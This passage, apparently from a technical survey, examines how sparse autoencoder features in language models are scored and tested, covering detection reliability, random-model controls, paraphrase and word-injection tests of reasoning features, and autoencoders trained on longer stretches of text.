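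In a variant of the test, all five examples activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. If a feature only marks whether a concept is present, its weak and strong examples should look alike, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and purely on/off.

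### Recent figures and their stability

Recent estimates differ widely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used a form of detection to score 200 random features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences for each, and found an average accuracy of 90%. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) ran a similar test on a million-feature dictionary for the same model, and 1,347 of the 2,061 features they scored (65%) reached at least 0.9.

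But Tian and colleagues had started with 10,000 random features. They dropped the rest because the features were too rare or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The share of the original 10,000 that would have reached 0.9 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the dropped features would have, to 93%, if all of them would have. In the sample of 200 random features from a Gemma 3 27B dictionary, described earlier, only 22.5% showed a coherent pattern. These studies use different dictionaries and standards, so they don't give a single share for features in general.

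van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature's score stays the same when the procedure changes. They scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, on windows of 32 tokens, and changed one choice at a time. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. Detection was the most stable test overall:

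| What changed | Reliability in Pythia-160M | Reliability in Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The ten features with the highest detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten from another draw no more than expected by chance. This may be partly because the features' true scores are similar, since reliability is low when real differences are small compared with the noise. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

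Average scores were much steadier than those of individual features. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, where 0.5 is chance. An average over a few hundred features is therefore more reliable than the score of any one of them. But van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did, so a small difference between two published averages may not reflect any difference between the dictionaries.

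### Whether short windows put document-level features at a disadvantage

Short windows can distort scores as well as labels. Suppose the label "legal text" is right for a feature that is on throughout legal documents. A nine-token window from a lease might read "on the first day of the month and the". If half of the legal windows look this ordinary and the judge rejects them, it classifies 50% of the legal windows correctly. Even if it classifies all the other windows correctly, the detection score is (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. A feature for the word "hereby" can score 100% with a window of any length.

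The size of this disadvantage depends on how much text someone needs to recognise the property. Nine tokens are plenty to identify Korean or base64, but it may take a few sentences to identify a subject and several pages to identify a genre. The disadvantage should therefore be small for language features but could be large for genre features.

Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation, which requires a judgement on every token, because in detection the judge does not have to find the exact token. But a feature that stays on at a steady level is also easy to simulate if the judge can tell from the window what kind of document it comes from.

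There is some direct evidence that windows leave out text that features need. Tian and colleagues cut each example down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, and found that many features no longer activated. They kept only the features that still activated on at least 90% of their shortened examples, and accept that this may favour simpler ones. Together with the filter for rare features, this removed 51% of the features in a 65,000-feature Gemma dictionary and 79% in the million-feature one. These figures don't show how many features failed because of the shortening alone. Shortening also moves the active token close to the start of the text, which could stop a feature from activating even if it didn't need the missing text.

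Another result suggests that many features depend on particular tokens. Paulo and Belrose tested features with a small model that turns each example into one vector for the whole passage. A feature scores well if its activating examples lie closer to each other than to other text. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human performance on the intruder test, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model captures the general context but misses the active tokens. Missing those tokens would matter less if most features followed the subject of the passage. This evidence is weak, though, because the model has just 22 million parameters and may represent subjects poorly too.

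### Scrambled and random models

A dictionary could also score well by reflecting regular patterns in text rather than anything the language model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others, which the team could not interpret, were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code. They concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

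The automated scores did not reflect this difference. In simulation, features from the scrambled model had a higher median score than features from the trained one. The scrambled model had more single-token features, and they were purer, with the same token appearing even at the weakest activations, so their activations were easy to predict from their labels. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the scrambled model's, which did about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

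Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (They say the 2023 scores effectively separated trained from random models, but the scrambled model had the higher median.) They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the normal models, the same models before any training, and versions with weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. They used fuzzing to score 100 features from each autoencoder.

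The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that the word "tasks" had a different vector each time, scored close to chance.

A simple explanation for the control result is that the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "tasks" even in a model that has learned nothing, as long as the word always starts from the same vector. Labels can make these features seem more complex than they are. In one random model, a feature's top examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it was active at "Stark" in each, but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

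Heap and colleagues then measured how tied each feature is to particular tokens. They added up a feature's activation on each token across its top examples, divided by the total to get shares *p*, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models it increased towards the later layers, while in random models it was generally lower and did not show this increase. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with a high score, which means they responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate label. Any document-level feature that scores well should be in this group, but so should a feature for colour words, so entropy doesn't distinguish features that follow a category of words from those that follow a whole passage.

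Heap and colleagues argue that average scores can't show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. Tests of how features affect a model's output are more discriminating. Claude was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, when it guessed which tokens the features of the scrambled one-layer model promote. Paulo and colleagues scored labels by how well they described the text a model wrote while a feature was artificially active, and features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly differently from those of a random one.

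Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for normal training. The similar scores are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because the constraint still allowed learning. A direction of length one with a component of 0.8 along its random start can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned perpendicular direction (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder, which determines when a feature is on, was also free to learn.

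A stricter version set the encoder's directions at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. So even a random direction in a trained language model sometimes picks out text with a recognisable theme, much as random directions in BERT did. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

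### What a high score establishes

A high detection score is good evidence that a label separates the text that activates a feature from random text of the same kind. But a label can score high even if the feature is off for most text that contains the labelled concept, because activating text makes up a far larger share of the test than of real documents. Paulo and colleagues put the share of text that activates a given feature below 0.01%. If 100 of a million windows activate the feature, and the label fits 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the detection score and the feature's specificity for the labelled concept are both 90%. The concept is also present in about 100,000 windows where the feature is off, so the feature's sensitivity is below 0.1%.

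In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL against a stricter standard, which requires a neuron to activate on all text that refers to the labelled concept and on nothing else. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled those concepts. Features usually score better than neurons, but their labels could also score well without being accurate.

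Labels can also score well when the division between features is arbitrary. *DECODE* (2026) describes a case in which two features each respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason for the division. The label "mathematical terms" could score well for both, since random text contains few such terms. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared features that switch off when an adjective joins a noun with features that stay on. The two groups had similar scores, though the features that switched off tended weakly to score lower.

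A low score is poor evidence that a feature is polysemantic. The Gemma feature that makes the model produce words about reputation scored only 0.6 on detection, although its effect on the output is easy to describe. Among the features Paulo and colleagues tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to explain.

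## Testing features with altered and newly written text

Random samples of text seldom contain the cases that would distinguish two possible labels for a feature. For example, contracts without the word "hereby" are the clearest test of whether a feature responds to that word or to legal documents, but few contracts omit it. Researchers can write such cases or create them by editing existing text, then check whether the feature activates.

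A quick way to test a feature's label is to have a language model write new text from it and check whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the published label "web development instructions". Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all, but texts written from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Another feature had the published label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper chose these two cases to promote its own labeling method, so they show only that such errors exist. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends also testing labels on hard negatives, which are texts that closely resemble the activating ones but lack the concept.

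### New texts that resemble the old ones

Like the intruder test, the sensitivity test that Tian and colleagues designed uses no labels, so a bad label can't make a feature look unreliable:

1. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model in sequences of 128 tokens and collected 15 activating examples for each feature, ten of which were the strongest. They kept ten tokens on either side of the active one.
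2. They showed GPT-4.1-mini the examples, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for new texts that kept whatever the examples had in common.
3. They ran ten new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activated it.

In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Some labels therefore correctly describe the text that turns a feature on, even though the feature often stays off on other text that fits the label.

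Some texts might have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated the feature's real examples poorly. To check this, human annotators compared texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 imitations that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that were themselves real examples. With only 24 texts in the second group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in quality, but the imitations were clearly not poor in general.

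Some failures may occur simply because the word meant to activate the feature appears too early in the new text. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before that word, and failures were more common in these texts. Eight of the features with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that this was the cause for three of them.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature activates instead of a broader one in some cases where the broader one applies.

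High sensitivity does not show whether a feature follows a word or the wider passage, because the new texts preserve both. If every example mentions watermelon in a passage about food, the new texts probably will too, so a feature for the word "watermelon" and a feature for passages about food could both score 100%.

### Features that fail on their own shortened examples

For the question of context, the filter described earlier is more useful than the study's main result. It excluded any feature that was active on fewer than 90% of its own shortened examples, which left only ten tokens before the active one. The table gives the averages for several dictionaries of each size, all for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

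| Features in the dictionary | Features tested on shortened examples | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 78.8% |

These shares count only the features excluded by the shortening. The filter for rare features seems to have removed few, since the team started with 2,500 features per dictionary. In a second collection of 112 smaller dictionaries, the shortening excluded 35.6% of features on average.

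This is good evidence that many features depend on more than a short phrase. But the excluded features don't necessarily follow a whole document, because the missing information could have been just 15 tokens back. The filter is also strict. With 15 examples, a feature fails if it is off in as few as two, and some examples may have been weak activations that a small change could switch off.

The excluded features also did poorly on the new texts. In the second collection, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the exclusions and 0.98 after, which implies an average of roughly 0.55 for the excluded features. The new texts were also short, so a feature that needed a lot of preceding text would have looked unreliable. The main results therefore describe the features that work on short text.

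### Why a feature can disappear from a paraphrase

When a paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, a feature that follows the subject should stay on, while one that follows a particular word should often switch off. But in a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features, a feature can also switch off because others now score higher.

Suppose *k* is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0 on the original text. On the paraphrase they score 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The second feature's score has barely changed, but its activation falls from 3.1 to zero because it now ranks third.

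Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in GPT-2 that are active on a text become inactive on its paraphrase. They averaged the token vectors of each text into one vector and compared the active features of the original and the paraphrase. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In one case, a feature just inside the cutoff at rank 128 fell to rank 155, although the sentence kept its content.

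Sensitivity fell most for rare features, which were active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors. Their average sensitivity dropped from 0.645 to 0.497 when *k* rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with sensitivity lower in larger dictionaries and higher when more features were active. They studied other models and mostly other types of autoencoder, and tested individual tokens rather than averages, so neither pattern seems safe to generalise.

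Huang and colleagues also changed the training so that features active on a text would still rank above competing features on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction, so some of the features lost under paraphrase could have been kept active. The change did not help in Gemma 2 9B. The study also can't show how many of the lost features had followed the meaning. A feature near the cutoff is weakly active, perhaps because its concept only loosely fits the text. Huang and colleagues also accept that some rare features may follow wording that a paraphrase is bound to change.

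### Injecting words into ordinary text

The most thorough study of this kind concerns features for reasoning. Language models often solve a problem by writing out their steps. Several research groups have looked for the features involved in this reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and selecting the features whose activations differ most. But solutions also contain typical wording, such as "wait" and "let me", and this method would also select a feature for one of these words.

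Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay off when other text merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay on when someone rewords a piece of reasoning.

They took reasoning text from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile. Every input was at most 64 tokens long. For each feature and input, they recorded only the highest activation at any token. They then calculated Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

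*d* = (mean for reasoning text − mean for ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The team selected the 100 features with the highest *d* as candidates. They repeated the selection for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking method. The main experiment consists of 14 of these configurations and uses two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

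For each candidate, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most in reasoning text, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a three-word phrase. They calculated *d* again, this time between the altered and the original texts, and kept the highest of the eight values. Adding up the main configurations gives 1,400 candidates, some of which are the same feature selected with both datasets:

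| Effect of the best injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (*d* of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | 26% |

The share with at least a small effect was between 45% and 90% in the main configurations. In the other eight configurations, it ranged from 43% in both Gemma 2 models to 96% in a Gemma 3 model with a different ranking method.

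A small effect is weak evidence that a feature detects words. If activations followed a bell curve, a small effect (*d* = 0.2) would mean that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random original one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. For a large effect (*d* = 0.8), the figure is 71%. The 44% of candidates with large effects are therefore much better evidence than the 90% at the top of the range.

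Even a large rise may leave a feature below its usual level. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Ma and colleagues report that the mean activation rose from 417 to 550 after injection, close to the 558 they measured on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half its value of 144 on reasoning text. The means are probably close because of a few very high activations.

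### How tied features are to particular tokens

Ma and colleagues tested middle and later layers because they expected features there to depend least on particular words. To check this, they measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. In Gemma 3 4B, concentration was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, and they report similar trends in other models. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to look for single features for reasoning, if they exist.

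A stricter measure also suggests that word detectors are mostly in the early layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted features that one complete word dominates. They found only 364 among the 294,912 features across 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer. But their definition requires a feature's highest activation to exceed its second highest by a wide margin. A feature that responded equally strongly to every occurrence of its word would fail, so the true number of word detectors is probably much higher.

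The results of Ma and colleagues show that token concentration and word injection measure different things. In all seven layers of the main experiment, the candidates had a higher average concentration on the general questions than on the mathematics problems. Yet in five of those layers, fewer candidates responded to injected words on the general questions. A token-in-context feature could have high concentration and still not respond to injection. For example, if a feature activates on "the" only in mathematics, all of its activation falls on one token, but inserting "the" into a recipe does not activate it.

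### Counterexamples to a proposed meaning

Features that did not respond to injected words went through a further test. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro their strongest tokens and several activating examples. Gemini proposed what each feature might detect, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample:

- **False positives:** text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than 50% of its maximum on reasoning text.
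- **False negatives:** paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that activate it to less than 5% of that maximum.

In each round, Gemini wrote five texts of each kind and received the results. The procedure ended after ten rounds, or earlier if Gemini had produced three valid counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then made the final judgement.

None of the 248 features in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 features in the other eight configurations. An appendix gives the number of rounds for 153 features, 75% of which took at most two rounds.

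The counterexamples are the most informative part. One Gemma 3 4B feature was strongly active on examples such as a problem about dividing 17 candies between two children. Gemini suggested that the feature detects first-person planning, with phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". The feature was strongly active on a text about checking car tyres that began "First, I need to determine", but nearly off on a paraphrase of the candy problem that did the same division without those first-person phrases.

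This is convincing evidence that the feature doesn't follow arithmetic reasoning in general, but weaker evidence about what it does follow. First-person planning is a single concept that can extend over a whole passage, so a feature for it could be both monosemantic and document-level. Other features had narrower descriptions. One responded to the pronoun "I" in statements of intent, and another to nouns such as "process" and "topic".

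Some of the counterexamples are also open to dispute. A text about working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf counts as a false positive, although the task involves some reasoning. One of the supposed paraphrases begins "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". In the original, a writer plans how to answer a question about ethics, but the new version only states a conclusion, so a reasoning feature that switched off there would be working correctly.

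### A theorem on sparsity and cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for typical wording. In their model, the activation vector on reasoning text has two parts:

**h** = *a***v** + *b***g**

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along direction **v**. The second part, **g**, represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, spreads evenly over *n* other perpendicular directions, and has an average squared length of one. The autoencoder has a feature for each of these directions, and the activations minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values.

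Because the directions are perpendicular, the penalty simply moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. A cue of size *a* is reduced to *a* − λ/2. The random part has the same total size however many directions it covers, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of *b*/√*n*. When *n* is large enough, most of them fall below λ/2 and are set to zero.

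The theorem puts a limit on how much of the random part survives. If we measure this by energy, the sum of the squared activations, the average is at most

*b*² √(2/π) e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

The quantity *u* is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coordinate. With λ = 0.2 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the random part has an energy of 1 before the penalty:

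| Directions (*n*) | Typical coordinate | *u* | Upper limit on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

About a third of the coordinates exceed the threshold at 100 directions, but only about one in 370 does at 900. In both cases, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.9, keeping 81% of its energy. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders, where a fixed number of active features can represent only a shrinking share of the random part.

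The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that different pieces of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If the model had one direction for "this text is reasoning", that direction would behave exactly like **v**, and the autoencoder would keep it. The theorem therefore implies that the autoencoder favours properties with a single stable direction over those spread across many, regardless of how much text they cover. For example, it could keep "this text is in French" as easily as "wait".

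The theorem also treats the autoencoder's directions as fixed, whereas real training can learn new directions for common combinations. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of training.

### Whether the tests favour word detectors

Several choices in the study, including the use of short inputs, could have made word detectors look more common than they are. A 64-token passage may contain "wait" but not the mistake that the writer is about to correct. According to an appendix, the samples were truncated. If the team kept only the start of each solution, this would help explain why so many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

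Taking the highest activation at any token could also have changed which features became candidates. Consider two invented features:

| | Highest activation: reasoning text | Highest activation: ordinary text | Mean activation: reasoning text | Mean activation: ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at 3 throughout reasoning, and at one token in each ordinary text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| On at 8 at a single "wait" in each reasoning text | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

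The first feature follows the passage almost perfectly, but its highest activation is the same in both kinds of text, so it would not become a candidate. Its mean activation over all 64 tokens would differ between them. Ma and colleagues used the highest value to reduce the influence of text length and repeated words, which is a reasonable aim, but selecting by the mean might have produced a different list.

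The injection test has a related weakness. It shows that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the surrounding text has no effect. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found is active throughout French text and also on French names in other languages. Inserting three French words into English passages would probably raise its highest activation in most of them, so the test might well classify it as driven by tokens. Ma and colleagues do not report trying their procedure on a feature with an established document-level meaning. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether any feature could avoid that classification.

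Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, with feedback after every round, and needed only three successes. This is a fair way to refute the claim that a feature always follows reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the feature fails on normal text. A feature that was right 95% of the time might still not pass.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, but it adds little evidence. They amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and the model's scores on two sets of difficult questions stayed the same or fell. One feature lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Such a large drop may only mean that amplifying the feature disrupted the model, and the researchers don't consider steering a reliable test of what a feature represents.

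They limit their conclusions to single features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text. A feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or the model could spread reasoning across many features or represent it nonlinearly. Some evidence suggests that the choice of autoencoder matters. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), an autoencoder trained on longer stretches of text still detected 66% of passages with backtracking after cue words were removed, while two ordinary autoencoders detected under 5%.

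### Keeping the words and changing the surroundings

Word injection changes a few words and keeps the surrounding text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, did roughly the opposite. They altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways but kept the words at which they measured the features the same. Some alterations changed the surrounding context or format, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence, while others were small local edits to punctuation or wording.

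They looked for features whose activation changed substantially and in a consistent direction, such as upwards in at least four of five versions, and averaged the size of these changes. Changes to the context or format had a larger average effect than local edits in all 27 autoencoders, which covered eight language models. This was also true for each of the 1,000 prompts when the results were averaged over the autoencoders. On new versions of the prompts, the selected features' activation changed in the predicted direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features.

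A feature that detected only a word would not change here, because the word is still present. The result therefore shows that, in a wide range of models, some features at a given word depend strongly on the surrounding text. But Mei and Ma selected the features that changed most, so the result doesn't show what share of features behaves this way. The comparison may also partly reflect how much text each change affected. An extra sentence alters more of the input than a new comma does, and for each type of change they tested at several strengths, stronger versions generally had larger effects.

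A feature can respond to context without being document-level. Adding an irrelevant sentence changes the subject of the nearby text and the position of every later word, and changing the format can add new symbols. A feature for any of these would respond. To isolate a document-level property, the altered text would have to change that property while keeping the length, position and format the same, much as Deng and colleagues did when they put the same noun after sentences in different languages.

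## Training sparse autoencoders on longer stretches of text

Many of the features described so far follow particular words, including a large share of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested. Either the language model represents text largely word by word, or ordinary training pushes autoencoders towards words. To find out which, several research groups have kept the language model fixed and changed how they train the autoencoder. If features for subjects, styles and genres then become more common, the model's vectors already contained that information and ordinary training missed it.

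### What ordinary training assumes about neighbouring tokens

The observation in *Priors in Time* that ordinary training treats tokens as independent follows from the form of the loss. Minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to looking for the most probable feature activations, given the vectors and an assumption about which activations are likely in the first place. The penalty determines that assumption, called a prior. The total penalty for a text is the sum of the penalties at its tokens. If **f**ₜ stands for the activations at position *t* and R for the penalty, the prior is therefore a product:

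P(**f**₁, **f**₂, …) ∝ e^(−λR(**f**₁)) × e^(−λR(**f**₂)) × …

Multiplying the probabilities in this way treats the features at each token as independent of those at other tokens. Under this prior, a cookery feature that is active at one token is no more likely to be active at the next. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

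With real vectors, by contrast, the team found that a weighted sum of the vectors for 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. Even 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22% when each vector has 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B. The number of dimensions the vectors occupy also rose steadily through the text, so later tokens probably need more features than earlier ones.

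A wrong prior doesn't prevent an autoencoder from learning persistent features, as the language features in ordinary dictionaries show. To see what ordinary features follow in practice, the team split each text's sequence of vectors into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy, much as an audio filter separates bass from treble. They then compared each part with the feature activations, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1:

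| Activations from | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary types of autoencoder | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| The predictable part of the new method | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| The novel part of the new method | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The new method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention layer to predict each vector from earlier ones and a sparse autoencoder to encode the remainder. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. Ordinary features tended to group tokens by word, such as one "and" with another from elsewhere in the story.

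The first row of the table is good evidence that ordinary features tend to represent fast-changing information. The second row is weaker evidence about single features, because the predictable part has no sparsity limit and does not break a passage down into a few features that someone could label. The labeled examples in the paper all come from the novel part. The predictable part supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. The predictable part may therefore be much the same in every text.

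The layer also matters. About four-fifths of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated. The team suggests that late layers discard context that isn't needed to choose the next token. If so, ordinary autoencoders may suit those layers well.

### Rewarding agreement with the previous token

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, still compute feature activations at every token, but they train some features to activate similarly from one token to the next. They call the first 20% of a dictionary of about 16,000 features high-level and the rest low-level. The high-level features are trained to reconstruct each vector on their own. The full dictionary is also trained to reconstruct it, so the low-level features come to represent what the high-level features miss.

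Only the high-level features are subject to an extra term, the contrastive loss. Training uses pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. If **z**ᵢ holds the high-level activations at a token in pair *i*, **z**ᵢ′ those at the token before it, and *s* is cosine similarity, the loss for the pair is

−log [ exp *s*(**z**ᵢ, **z**ᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp *s*(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ′) ]

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles swapped. Suppose there are four pairs. If a token's activations have a similarity of 0.8 with those of its own neighbour and 0.1 with those of the other three, the loss is 0.91. If the features respond only to individual words and all four similarities are 0.1, it rises to 1.39. It is also 1.39 if the features never change and all four similarities are 1, so a feature gains nothing by being on everywhere.

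To find out what the features capture, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations for the last 20 tokens of each exam question in a set. They trained the probes to identify the question's subject (meaning), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). In both Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model, probes using the new features did clearly better on meaning and context than probes using ordinary ones, with little or no loss on syntax.

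Changes to the training show what produces this result. The table gives the change in accuracy for probes that use five features in the Pythia model:

| Change to the training | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token from the last 25 or so | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the dictionary high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make only 10% of it high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
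| Replace the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The context test is close to the training objective, since the contrastive loss already rewards features that distinguish one text from another. Features could do well on it by responding to anything specific to a question, such as a recurring name. The subject test is more informative, because questions on the same subject share no text. In the first row, comparing more distant tokens made the features much better at recognising the question but slightly worse at recognising its subject.

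The team also measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how far the model's own vector moved. In Gemma, the new design averaged 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same split but no contrastive loss, showed the reverse, with 0.15 for high-level features and 0.12 for low-level ones. Over the whole dictionary, the figure was 0.13 for the new design and 0.13 to 0.14 for the others. The contrastive loss seems to have separated steady features from jumpy ones without making the dictionary steadier overall.

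A steady feature can still follow spelling. One feature is labeled "words related to Colorado or colon", and it belongs to the high-level group if its numbering follows the paper's convention. Steady features can also stay active after the subject changes. Some did when the team joined four unrelated texts, presumably because the model still carried information from earlier ones.

### Averaging the vectors first

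*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an otherwise ordinary sparse autoencoder on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of a chat. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens. A feature for a property of the whole turn, with a strength of 1 on every token, averages 1, while a feature for a single word, with a strength of 10 on only one token, averages 0.1. If only one feature can be active, it will be the word feature at that word's token, but the whole-turn feature in the average.

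This suggests how ordinary training could miss a document-level property present in every vector. At each token, a few strong local features may take up all the available places, so the feature for a weak but constant property never becomes active. Averaging removes most of that competition, but a feature for "the" with a strength of 10 on every tenth token still averages 1, the same as a feature with a strength of 1 on every token.

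Der and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model, and dictionaries of 32,768 features. The table gives the squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared length of the vectors, so a score of 1 is what an autoencoder would get by always returning zero:

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
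| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate autoencoders | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged autoencoder reconstructs single-token vectors much worse than returning zero would. This is a serious limitation because the model computes with those vectors. An attention head that spread its weight evenly over a turn would compute something like the average, but nothing guarantees that any head does this. A feature found only in averages might not match anything the model represents at a particular position.

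The nested design addresses this by training one autoencoder on both tasks:

loss = Σₜ ‖**x**ₜ − **x̂**ₜ‖² + α‖**x̄** − **x̂**_inner‖²

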